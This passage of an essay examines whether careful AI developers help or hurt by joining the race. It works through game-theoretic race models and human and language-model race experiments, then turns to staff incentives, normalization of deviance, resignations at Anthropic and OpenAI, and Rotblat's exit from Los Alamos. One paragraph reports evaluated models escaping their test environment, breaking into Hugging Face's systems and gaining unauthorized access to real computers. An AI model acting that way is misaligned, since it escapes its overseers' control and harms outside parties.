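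A lead gives maintainers time to fix flaws, but they need a lot of it. If attackers got an equally good model six months later, maintainers would have to fix about 800 flaws a month to clear that backlog before then. A careful company in this position might do more good by paying for repairs, or by using its models to write and test them, than by finding another thousand flaws.

The same figures are a bigger problem for wide access. If everyone had received the model on the same day as Anthropic, attackers could have started looking for those flaws at once. Zuckerberg replies that open models also help people make repairs. He cites Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which recently used open models to patch vulnerabilities while handling a security incident. He expects superintelligence eventually to make most of the world's code verifiably secure. But until then, he wants AI companies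 to share unfinished versions of their models with the US government so that it can protect critical systems before the public release. That would give defenders the head start that the careful-company argument recommends, and immediate access for everyone would remove it.

### The law, and where the comparison misses

The weakest part of LaPierre's slogan is the word "only". Laws can affect how many dangerous people have guns, and RAND reported increased confidence in its final review that requiring a permit to buy a gun may reduce homicides. The participation argument has the same weakness if it treats careful companies as the only alternative to careless ones, because governments could set rules for both.

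Advocates of wide access accept a role for law, but mostly in punishing or regulating harmful uses. Howard argues that governments should regulate how people use AI, not how they develop it, because a model can't hurt anyone until someone uses it. That reasoning works for a model that only answers questions, but not for one that might act against its developer during training or testing. Law also helps less between countries because there is no world police force, so the case for arming the good is stronger for a government facing a hostile state than for a company facing another under the same laws.

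The comparison overlooks that a careful researcher may take a job that someone less careful would otherwise have filled. LaPierre wanted to add good people with guns to a world that already had bad ones, but this researcher replaces someone instead of adding to the number of people building AI, and may work on preventing accidents. The evidence on right-to-carry laws is of very little use in judging that choice. The participation argument also doesn't depend on a final confrontation, since a careful company can do good just by making its own systems safer or by developing a method that others adopt.

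Founding a company does add a gun, and so does an existing company's decision to build a more powerful model than anyone else has. In the cities that Donohue and colleagues studied, crime rose even though most people with new permits may never have misused their guns, partly because thieves got hold of some of the guns and police solved fewer crimes. A careful developer could likewise keep every promise and still make the world more dangerous if careless developers learn enough from its work.

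## What models and experiments of a race predict for a careful developer

A careful developer can keep its promises only as long as its competitive position allows. Game theorists and economists have built mathematical models of AI races to work out how much safety a developer can maintain when rivals are close behind. More recently, researchers have paid people to play such races as games and have had language models play them too. These races are far too simple to forecast what a real company will do, but they help show which facts determine how careful the leading developer can be, and its intentions matter less than one might hope.

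### How much safety the leader can afford

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The outcome then depends only on the winner's *s*, which is the probability that its AI works safely rather than causing a disaster.

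Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, its rival can do one of two things:

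- It can accept defeat, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it.
- It can undercut the leader. To finish first it must drop its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, so winning is worth almost *s* − *D*.

Undercutting pays when *s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader can therefore hold a safety level of *D*/*e* (or 1, if *D*/*e* is larger than that). If it tries to be any safer, the rival overtakes it. With a lead of 0.3, the results are:

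| Rival's enmity | Safest level the leader can hold | Risk of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 or less | 1 | 0% |

Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity and mentioned unequal enmities only as a possible refinement. But the limit depends only on the size of the lead and the rival's enmity, so the derivation extends easily to a leader that is more public-spirited than its rival. A leader with no enmity, facing a rival with an enmity of 1, can still hold only 0.3.

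A leader who only wants to avoid disaster ends up running a 70% risk of one through a series of small cuts to safety. Suppose it starts with complete safety, a level of 1. The rival takes first place by choosing a safety level just below 0.7. The leader can retake first place by dropping to just below 1, and it should, because its AI would still be much safer than the rival's. The rival then cuts a little more, and so does the leader. At every step the leader is right that its own victory would be safer than the rival's, as in the participation argument. The process ends when the rival has no precautions left to drop and the leader is down to 0.3.

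The leader could do better by binding itself to complete safety, as long as the rival knew this. The rival would then win with a safety level just below 0.7, and the risk would be about 30% instead of 70%. If the rival instead expected the leader to cut corners, it would drop all its own precautions and win with none. A leader with a very large lead does better by competing; against a rival with an enmity of 1, the lead must be more than 0.5.

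Goodwill matters more in the runner-up than in the leader. If the runner-up's enmity is no larger than the gap between them, it never gains by undercutting the leader on safety, so it puts no pressure on the leader.

Another assumption of the model is that everyone agrees about the danger. A rival that doesn't believe in the risks, like some of those Karnofsky has in mind, would drop all its precautions to win even if its enmity were only 0.1, because it thinks they slow it down and achieve nothing. The leader in the example could then keep its precautions at only 0.3, but it could be completely safe against an equally friendly rival that understood the danger. Convincing a rival of the risk can therefore matter as much as reducing its enmity.

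Enmity can also change. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added a pledge to the model, in which every firm promises before the race to give away a share of any enormous profits from AI. This makes losing less bad for a firm. If the firms valued the chosen causes as highly as their own profits, pledging half would cut an enmity of 1 to 0.5 and let the leader double its safety from 0.3 to 0.6. If they valued those causes only half as highly, the leader could raise its safety to 0.45. The benefit depends on all the firms joining and on the winner keeping its promise, though by then it might be powerful enough to ignore a court.

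### What one more team does to the risk

A careful company that enters the race also changes how close the teams are to each other. If *n* teams have capabilities scattered at random between 0 and some maximum, they divide that range into *n* + 1 pieces of equal average length. The lead is the piece between the top two teams, so on average it is the range divided by *n* + 1. Adding a team therefore shrinks the average lead, which reduces safety.

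Here are the results for a range of 0.9 and an enmity of 1:

| Teams | Average lead | Average risk if teams know everyone's capability | Average risk if no team knows any capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.30 | 70% | 55% |
| 3 | 0.225 | 77.5% | 70% |
| 5 | 0.15 | 85% | 82% |

The last column includes the case where teams do not know their own capability. Not knowing makes the race safer here because the worst risks come from teams that know they are nearly tied.

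These averages assume the newcomer is as hostile as everyone else, but a careful one would be less so. When enmities differ, the newcomer's effect on the risk depends on how far ahead or behind it arrives. Suppose an existing leader is 0.3 ahead of its rival and both have an enmity of 1, so the risk is 70%. A careful newcomer with an enmity close to zero leaves the risk at 70% if it arrives just behind the leader. If it takes a narrow lead, as frontier companies often do, the risk rises. With a lead of 0.1 over the old leader, for example, it can hold a safety level of only 0.1, and the risk is 90%. It would have to arrive more than 0.3 ahead to reduce the risk by winning.

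That result counts strongly against the participation argument, but the model leaves out the route to influence that Karnofsky found most exciting, which is finding a way to make safety slow teams down less and sharing it. Suppose we add this to the model, and precautions slow a team down only half as much. The rival then has to give up twice as much safety to close the same gap, and the leader's limit becomes 2*D*/*e*. In the first example, the safety level rises from 0.3 to 0.6 without any change in the teams' motives. A careful newcomer that finds and shares such a method could more than make up for narrowing the lead.

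Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies the speed of a race instead of its winner's precautions. In the model, each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake, but each lab counts only its own share of that loss and also gains by arriving before the others. In the main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates the engineering of AI systems to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule chosen for the labs' joint benefit, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%.

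Gan takes the 75% from a published scenario as an assumption, so these figures aren't a forecast, and the comparisons between them are more useful. Adding labs makes each one race harder, at least if the danger from the whole industry at a given level of effort stays the same. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the world gets much less of the benefit than if every lab had to slow down. Even requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would lower the risk only to about 54%, because the labs would still be racing.

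Gan's model assumes that all labs want the same thing, so it can't represent a lab that cares more than others about outsiders. Even the common rule leaves out losses to anyone but the labs. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closer to addressing whether careful entrants help. It also finds that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed, and that in a large enough market firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. But it concludes that a cautious public developer can sometimes improve matters by entering. This result supports entry by a government project more than entry by a private company, which also has to satisfy investors.

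### A race over many rounds

In the Armstrong model, every team chooses its safety level once. Real companies make this choice repeatedly and can react to each other, which might help a careful developer that is willing to lower its own safety level when a rival acts recklessly.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled such a race in *To regulate or not*. In each round, a team plays Safe or Unsafe. Safe costs a little, while Unsafe costs nothing and moves the team forward *v* times as fast as Safe. Teams earn some income each round, and the first to finish wins a much larger prize, or shares it if teams tie. A team that plays Unsafe may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of this grows with the share of rounds in which it plays Unsafe, up to *p*.

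When the race is short, the prize matters so much that the rest can be ignored. Call the prize 1, and count how much of it a team earns per unit of time:

| | Against a Safe team | Against an Unsafe team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A Safe team earns | 1/2 | 0 |
| An Unsafe team earns | (1 − *p*)*v* | (1 − *p*)*v*/2 |

Two Safe teams do better than two Unsafe ones if 1/2 is more than (1 − *p*)*v*/2, which means *p* is above 1 − 1/*v*. Even then, they may not play Safe. Han and colleagues assume that teams copy whoever is doing well, so Safe tends to spread only if it earns more than Unsafe against an even mix of both types. This requires 1/2 to be more than (1 − *p*) × 3*v*/2, which means *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*).

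If Unsafe is one and a half times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, the danger to the reckless is so great that Safe spreads without any help. Between 33% and 78%, all the teams would be better off if they all played Safe, but Unsafe takes over anyway. Below 33%, Unsafe takes over and the teams are better off for it. (The calculation leaves out everyone who isn't in the race, so it doesn't follow that the public should welcome a 30% risk.)

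Han and colleagues also included teams that start with Safe and then copy their opponent's last move. This hardly helps in a short race, because a team is already behind by the time it reacts. In a long race, where the income from each round matters more than the distant prize, both these teams and those that always play Safe do well. A careful developer's prospects therefore depend on how far away people think the finish is, and the short race is the case that applies to companies that expect decisive AI within a few years.

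More competitors make the problem worse because they make it more likely that at least one team plays Unsafe and wins. With several teams, there is no longer a range of conditions in which Safe spreads without help, and the range in which regulation is needed grows.

No team in this model plays Safe on principle. A team plays Safe because doing so earns it more, or because it hasn't yet copied a more successful team. In the real world, a developer that would play Safe whatever the payoff could survive if its investors let it, but the short race suggests that it would usually lose. The same group has since modelled voluntary commitments backed by sanctions, and these change which strategy earns the most.

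### What people do when they play

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online to play a version of this race, and 340 of them finished it. They played in pairs, each taking the role of a company. In every round a player earned points according to both players' choices:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
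| --- | --- | --- |
| You play Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| You play Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Playing Safe moved a player forward one step, and playing Unsafe moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a winner who had played Unsafe in every round, and half that for one who had played it in half the rounds.

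After the first round, 56% of choices were Unsafe both when the maximum risk was 60% and when it was 90%, although the researchers had predicted safer play at 90%. In the 10% group, which they added later, 64% were Unsafe. People's appetite for risk, measured by a choice of gambles, didn't predict how they played the race, though the researchers had expected it to.

The finding in the paper's title comes from an unplanned analysis. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. Someone with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe when level would have a 57% chance when one step behind. The result is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. In a simpler version that doesn't separate the cases by the players' last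 moves, the effect is slightly in the opposite direction.

The rules may also explain part of it. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could play Unsafe for the extra points without any risk. A company that has fallen hopelessly behind still takes a risk by neglecting safety if its AI can cause a disaster.

The rival's last move was a better predictor. If a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had chosen Unsafe as when the rival had also chosen Safe. This could be a small-scale race to the bottom, but it could also arise without players copying each other, if some pairs were more reckless than others throughout. When the researchers allowed for differences between pairs, the ratio fell to about 1.3 and was no longer quite statistically significant.

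So the experiment offers suggestive evidence that careful players follow careless ones, and weaker evidence that falling behind makes people careless. Its clearest result may be the failed prediction, since people played Unsafe more than half the time even when it could give them up to a 90% chance of losing everything. But the setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the experiment doesn't show how people would behave if their recklessness endangered others. The players also were not chosen for their concern about safety, as careful companies try to choose their staff.

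### What language models do

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same two-player race. They differed enormously in how often they chose Unsafe over the first five rounds:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
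| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. Behaviour varied widely from person to person, while most of the models kept to a narrow range.

This table is a poor basis for ranking the companies' values, because a model can give a sensible-looking answer without understanding the game. In a comprehension test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that wasn't among the seven, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Stronger models may do better. Changing the story around the game, or using code letters for the two moves, could also change how Qwen played, even though the rules stayed the same.

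Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, in which GPT-5-nano's play depended much more on how the prompt described its company's executive than on its position in the race. It chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, which seems consistent with the human study. But when the prompt described the executive as one of the two most risk-tolerant of six types, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last.

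This is one of the few results about racers with different motives, and it suggests that a player's motives can strongly affect its choices. It doesn't show that a cautious player can do well against reckless ones, and the formal models are much less encouraging on that point.

### When profit-seeking rivals pause

Competition doesn't always lead to a race, even between firms that care only about profit. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published in September shortly after Amodei's call for pacing, models two such firms. Each chooses how fast to advance, from a standstill to a maximum speed, and can change speed at any time. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances by itself, at a fraction *g* of that maximum. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within what can be made safe with this knowledge. If it goes beyond that limit, a disaster may permanently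 end both firms' profits, and the danger tends to grow the further it goes.

Each firm's profit rises at a rate *α* with its own capability and falls at a rate *β* with its rival's. Suppose the firms are level and exactly on the safety line. If both race instead of keeping pace with safety, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If a firm's rival will race regardless, slowing down reduces the firm's profit growth by a larger amount, (1 − *g*)*α*, because the rival's progress hurts it either way. Whether the firms race depends on how the danger compares with these two amounts.

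In one of the paper's examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so the two amounts are 0.5 and 1. The danger, or "effective hazard", is a single rate representing all the risk a firm would face by racing from the safety line. A pattern of behaviour is stable if neither firm can gain by being the only one to change.

| Effective hazard | Is racing stable? | Is pacing stable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
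| Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1 | No | Yes |

The middle row resembles Regan's example in that both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about alone if the other will race regardless. In the bottom row, a firm has reason to slow down even against such a rival, because avoiding the danger for a while is worth more than the lead it gives up.

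When pacing is stable, tied firms race until they reach the safety line and then move along it together. If they are somewhat past the line, they both pause until safety catches up. But if they are too far past it, they keep racing, because they would lose more by waiting than they would gain. An agreement to pause can therefore come too late for self-interested firms to want it.

If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader may wait for it. This fits Amodei's view that a leader can slow down by about as much as it is ahead. But waiting uses up the lead, so a careful company can't expect to pause and stay ahead.

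The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms also counted losses to society, pacing would be easier to sustain and racing would be the only stable outcome in fewer cases. In a simple extension with a constant hazard, if both firms give the losses to others the same weight as their own, they behave roughly as if the hazard were twice as high. A hazard of 0.4, at which racing would otherwise be the only stable outcome, is then treated as 0.8, and pacing becomes possible.

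But both firms have to count those losses. If only one does, the other still has the same reason to race at a hazard of 0.4, and once that firm is ahead, its rival's restraint does not lower the risk. In this model, concern for others is much more useful when rivals share it. A company may achieve more by persuading its competitors to care, or by supporting a law that makes them pay for the harm they might do, than by caring twice as much itself.

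Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can race for months before its rival finds out, and by then it has a lead the rival's response can't remove. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing survives only if the rival finds out soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that giving outside evaluators access to a company's unreleased models could help, which is the first step of Amodei's plan.

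Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information, because teams in their model take more risks when they know how close the race is. But those teams choose only once and can't punish anyone for cheating. Fudenberg and Koh's answer seems more relevant to companies that meet again and again, but it depends on the companies using what they learn to hold each other to a slower pace. Without such an arrangement, a company that learns a rival is three weeks behind may only get scared and hurry.

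The model also doesn't let any firm speed up safety research, which is much of what careful developers say they join the field to do. If a firm could, both thresholds would fall. Raising *g* from one half to three quarters would lower them to 0.25 and 0.5. At a constant hazard of 0.6, where the firms might previously have either raced or paced, racing would no longer be stable. A careful developer that raised *g* this much would make it in its rivals' own interest to slow down, even if they never came to share its concern.

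## How competition can change a developer's motives, or what they lead to

Models of an AI race assume that each developer's motives are fixed and predict what it will do. In a real company, years of competition can change those motives. A company can also become less careful while everyone in it still wants what they wanted when they joined. The two cases look much the same from outside, because outsiders mostly see shorter tests and weaker promises.

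At least four processes could produce them:

- The motive changes. People who came to reduce a danger start to care more about money or status.
- The motive stays the same, but judgment bends. People believe whatever makes it comfortable to carry on.
- The people change. Worried staff leave, and ambitious ones take their places.
- Motives and judgment both stay sound, but as rivals speed up, the same wish to reduce harm recommends less caution.

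All of these can happen in one company at once, but some weaken the participation argument more than others. A developer that picks its people well and watches itself closely might avoid greed, self-deception and bad hiring, but good character doesn't protect it when reducing harm seems to require less caution.

### Money and status

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI at more than $1 trillion. Both companies pay staff partly in shares, so many of the people best placed to warn of dangers would lose money if investors took their warnings seriously.

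When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he said he would try to arrange his life so that he could comfortably leave or see his shares in the company lose value, but he still recognized "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A reader asked why he was taking shares at all. The reader thought that someone whose job is to help decide what Claude should be like shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by concluding that more training would be unsafe. It's a fair question, since a company could pay the few people in such jobs entirely in cash.

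This shows that the temptation exists, but there is much less evidence that people have given in to it. Jacob Coxon and Shaya Zarkesh, two researchers who quit Anthropic in 2026 and then criticized it publicly, did not accuse their colleagues of selling out. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, writes that the company selects for altruistic staff, and that he is confident Amodei is driven by "an immense care for the world". Coxon said that people at Anthropic understand the stakes well. He thought many staff at OpenAI had not deeply taken them in, but that fits people who never had the motive better than people who lost it.

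Status is harder to rule out as a motive than money, because a researcher who refuses shares still gains standing from working on the best model in the world. They may not notice how much that standing has come to matter to them.

### Comfortable beliefs

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and later led an internal infrastructure team. He left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it, and published his letter about three months later, in late November 2026.

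Zarkesh worries more about how Anthropic judges its competitors than about how it judges the danger of AI. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it doesn't trust others to lead. That is harder to defend if it thinks well of OpenAI, so it has an incentive to keep thinking badly of OpenAI. Individuals have a similar incentive, because people who see themselves as altruists find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may be doing harm. Zarkesh says he didn't realize how distorted his own reasoning had become until he left.

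People who leave can have comfortable beliefs too. Giving up a job like that is easier to live with if they believe the job was harmful, and Zarkesh says his doubts grew during three months of conversations outside the company. His account of where to look for the bias is still useful, because outsiders can compare a company's predictions about its rivals with what the rivals later do.

A whole organization can also lose its judgment without anyone noticing. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described one way this happens, which she called the normalization of deviance. She studied the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Engineers had known for years that the O-rings sealing the joints of its booster rockets were eroding in flight. But the shuttles came home safely each time, which made the erosion look more and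 more acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in freezing weather, but managers overruled them. By then, anyone who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe, although the burden of proof should have been on those who wanted to fly.

Vaughan thought NASA's managers were competent people who sincerely believed the launch was safe. She did not think they had weighed seven lives against a schedule.

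In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) list four conditions that lead to this kind of drift and argue that AI companies now meet all of them. Competition makes safety work feel like an obstacle. Companies treat each release that doesn't end in disaster as a reason to go ahead with the next. Warnings from the teams that find problems don't reach the executives who could act on them. Outside oversight loses its independence. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf before two of the planes crashed, and AI companies likewise write, run and enforce most of their own safety tests.

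The paper shows how a sincere company could drift, but doesn't establish that any AI company has. Barkett and colleagues studied three famous disasters, including the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, so their cases can't show how often organizations under similar pressure avoid disaster. But they cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of the same drift in every industry it covered, from oil and gas to health care. They concede that the evidence from AI so far, such as safety researchers resigning and companies rewriting their policies, is also consistent with companies learning under difficult conditions.

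Events in the summer of 2026 partly tested the normalization theory. In July, OpenAI models under evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. About a week apart, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had gained unauthorized access to real computers. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added safeguards. A company in which normalization was far advanced would have treated the break-ins as routine, so these responses count against the theory. But OpenAI later told reporters that it had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August, two days after publishing its report on the Hugging Face attack.

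### Who leaves and who arrives

A company can become less careful even if nobody in it changes their mind. Suppose half of its staff are worried about AI. Each year a fifth of the worried staff and a twentieth of the others leave, and only a quarter of their replacements are worried. After three years, only about a third of the staff are worried. Rapid growth would make that share fall faster.

OpenAI has lost several prominent safety researchers in this way. One was Jan Leike, who resigned in May 2024 saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (cited in paddo's 2026 blog post *I Agree With Jacob*). But Leike went to Anthropic, so his move made Anthropic more careful even though it made OpenAI less careful. Departures like his reduce the total care across companies most when people leave the frontier altogether, as Coxon did.

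There is less sign of this process at Anthropic. Zarkesh says few people leave, although the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma left with a public warning in February 2026. Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on overseeing models, wrote that among AI developers "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", which, if true, means worried people aren't disappearing from senior positions.

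A company founded on the participation argument may select its staff more subtly, because it attracts people who find the argument convincing, and those who stop believing it tend to leave. Those who remain can be as altruistic as ever and still agree far too easily on the belief that matters most. Zarkesh writes that biases are particularly hard to see when intelligent, well-intentioned colleagues share them.

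### When the same motive calls for less care

Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 in seven posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He thought Anthropic's staff were locked into the race because they believed nobody else would act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk".

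Coxon had been at Anthropic for a few months at most, by paddo's account, and did not work in safety, so the replies from colleagues who stayed are more informative than his thread. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend), said that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, also quotes Hubinger as saying that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

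Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Within a week, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

NASA's managers thought *Challenger* was safe to fly, but Hubinger doesn't think superintelligence is safe to build, so his judgment of the danger has not shifted in the way Vaughan described. As far as their public statements show, he and Coxon also agree about why Anthropic carries on. As Stanciuc reads it, one of them decided the reasoning was good enough to keep working under, and the other didn't.

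Zarkesh explains how such reasoning can make a company less careful without corrupting anyone. If you think Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, he writes, there is "a strong altruistic case for keeping Anthropic ahead", and compromising on safety to stay ahead becomes easier to justify. By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making AI more capable at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to think it desirable to push towards self-improving AI. He was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that risked falling behind.

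A small calculation shows how this can happen to a developer that has perfect judgment and wants only to minimize the total risk of catastrophe. Suppose that the first company to build superintelligence decides the outcome. If the rival is first, the risk is 20%. If the careful developer is first, the risk is 18% with no extra testing, 12% after three months of it, and 8% after six. But the rival may overtake the developer during testing. The chances of finishing first in this table are invented, and the total risk is calculated using them.

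| Rival's position | Testing | Chance the careful developer is first | Total risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A year behind | None | 90% | 18.2% |
| | 3 months | 85% | 13.2% |
| | 6 months | 80% | 10.4% (lowest) |
| Two months behind | None | 70% | 18.6% |
| | 3 months | 30% | 17.6% (lowest) |
| | 6 months | 10% | 18.8% |
| Level | None | 50% | 19.0% (lowest) |
| | 3 months | 10% | 19.2% |
| | 6 months | 0% | 20.0% |

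As the rival catches up, the developer goes from six months of testing to none. Its values haven't changed and it has chosen correctly every time, but it now lowers the risk by 1 percentage point, down from 9.6. If it added 2 points of risk by entering the field and speeding everyone up, the world would now be better off if it had never entered.

This process is the most serious problem for the participation argument, because it can happen even when the developer is sincere. This developer is neither greedy nor deceiving itself, and it already wants only to reduce harm, so wanting that more would not help. As in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, each cut follows from the participation argument. People who joined because that argument convinced them may be the last to notice that it no longer supports what they are doing.

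The calculation depends heavily on what the developer believes about its rival. Suppose the two are level, but the rival is more careful than the developer thinks, and the risk if the rival finishes first is really 14%. Skipping the tests then leaves a total risk of 16%, while three months of testing would have brought it down to 13.8%. The developer has added 2.2 percentage points of risk by thinking too badly of its rival, while believing it was choosing the safest course. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has an incentive to make this mistake. A biased view of competitors can lead a company to add substantial risk even if it is otherwise honest with itself about the danger.

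The table also treats the rival's speed as fixed, but one company can speed up because another has. According to 凤凰网科技 (2026), the technology desk of a Chinese news site, Coxon said in a question-and-answer session a week after he resigned that Anthropic had largely set off the latest race towards self-improving AI because its leaders believed such a race was inevitable. He thought that OpenAI had dropped side projects such as its video generator, Sora, because Anthropic was competing so hard. In the same article, Amodei repeats that if Anthropic goes too slowly, the wrong people will end up in control of the technology. Both could be right if Anthropic's rivals are less careful and its speed has made them hurry.

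### Telling adaptation from rationalization

A developer can fairly reply that adapting to rivals is sometimes right. When the rival in the table is two months behind, testing for six months leaves the world at more risk than testing for three. A developer that had promised to test for six months whatever happened would have to break its word or do harm. Someone who cares about the outcome should accept less caution if it really does lower the total risk.

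But a developer making excuses would say the same. Barkett and colleagues suggest looking at when a company changes its safety policies. If the company is learning, the changes should follow new information about safety, and if it is drifting, they should follow competitive events. The timing would help to identify learning, but it can't distinguish a developer that adapts honestly from one that rationalizes, because both change course when their rivals move.

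A better test of whether a developer is rationalizing is whether it becomes more cautious again when competition eases. The reasoning in the table also gives a developer reason to test for longer when a rival falls behind or proves more careful than expected. A developer that is rationalizing will treat bad news about its rivals as a reason to speed up, and will find fault with good news. Because people can justify almost any decision afterwards, it helps if the developer has written down in advance what would make it more or less careful.

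A developer that adapts honestly to competition also admits that the risk has gone up. If it shortens its tests because a rival is close, it should say that its system is now more dangerous than it would like. Outsiders should be suspicious if it concludes just then that the longer tests were never necessary. Since the developer would be safer if nobody were racing, it should support rules that slow everyone down, including rules that would make it lose its lead.

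By these standards, the evidence on Anthropic is mixed. It loosened some of its safety commitments as competition grew. But in the months when rivals were also starting to back a slower pace, it brought in outside evaluators, delayed its next large training run and moved a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Zarkesh gives it a great deal of credit for this, and it is what we would expect if Anthropic were adapting honestly to competition.

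Zarkesh is less confident that Anthropic could accept a pacing rule that put it at a disadvantage. OpenAI recently published the perplexity losses of its models. These measure how well a model predicts text, and frontier companies normally keep them among their most closely guarded secrets. Zarkesh sees this as a real act of good faith, because OpenAI had no assurance that its competitors would do the same. He also admits that OpenAI may favour a pacing rule based on this measure because such a rule would suit the company, and that the measure is only a rough guide to how much harm a model could do.

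So Anthropic could have good reasons to reject such a rule, but those reasons would also be convenient for it. Zarkesh thinks the company may find it hard to tell whether it is rejecting the rule because the reasons are good or because they are convenient. One way to find out would be for Anthropic to say which rule it would accept instead and how much of its lead it would give up under that rule.

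### Rotblat and the German bomb

The clearest test would be to remove the rival and see who stops. Manhattan Project scientists faced a situation close to that in 1944.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, realized in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible. He didn't want to build one. But after Germany invaded Poland, he feared that German scientists would, and he decided the only way to stop Hitler from using such a bomb was to be able to retaliate. His 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project* describes what followed. Early in 1944 he reached Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. Towards the end of that year, it became clear that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. Rotblat decided he no longer had a reason to be there, asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

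Most of Rotblat's colleagues stayed on the project. The reason he remembered hearing most often was scientific curiosity. People had spent years on the calculations and wanted to see whether they were right. Others thought that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and planned to take up the question of controlling it once there was peace. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers if they said so. Rotblat thought that all these people belonged to a minority with a social conscience, and that most of the scientists were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

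Until late 1944, nobody could have distinguished these people from Rotblat, because fear of a German bomb gave all of them a sufficient reason to be there. Once that reason had gone, many of them turned out to have others. The argument about Japan is the hardest to judge. It may have been a sincere response to a war that was still killing people, or a convenient replacement for the reason they had just lost. The work continued either way, and the first test took place less than seven months after Rotblat sailed.

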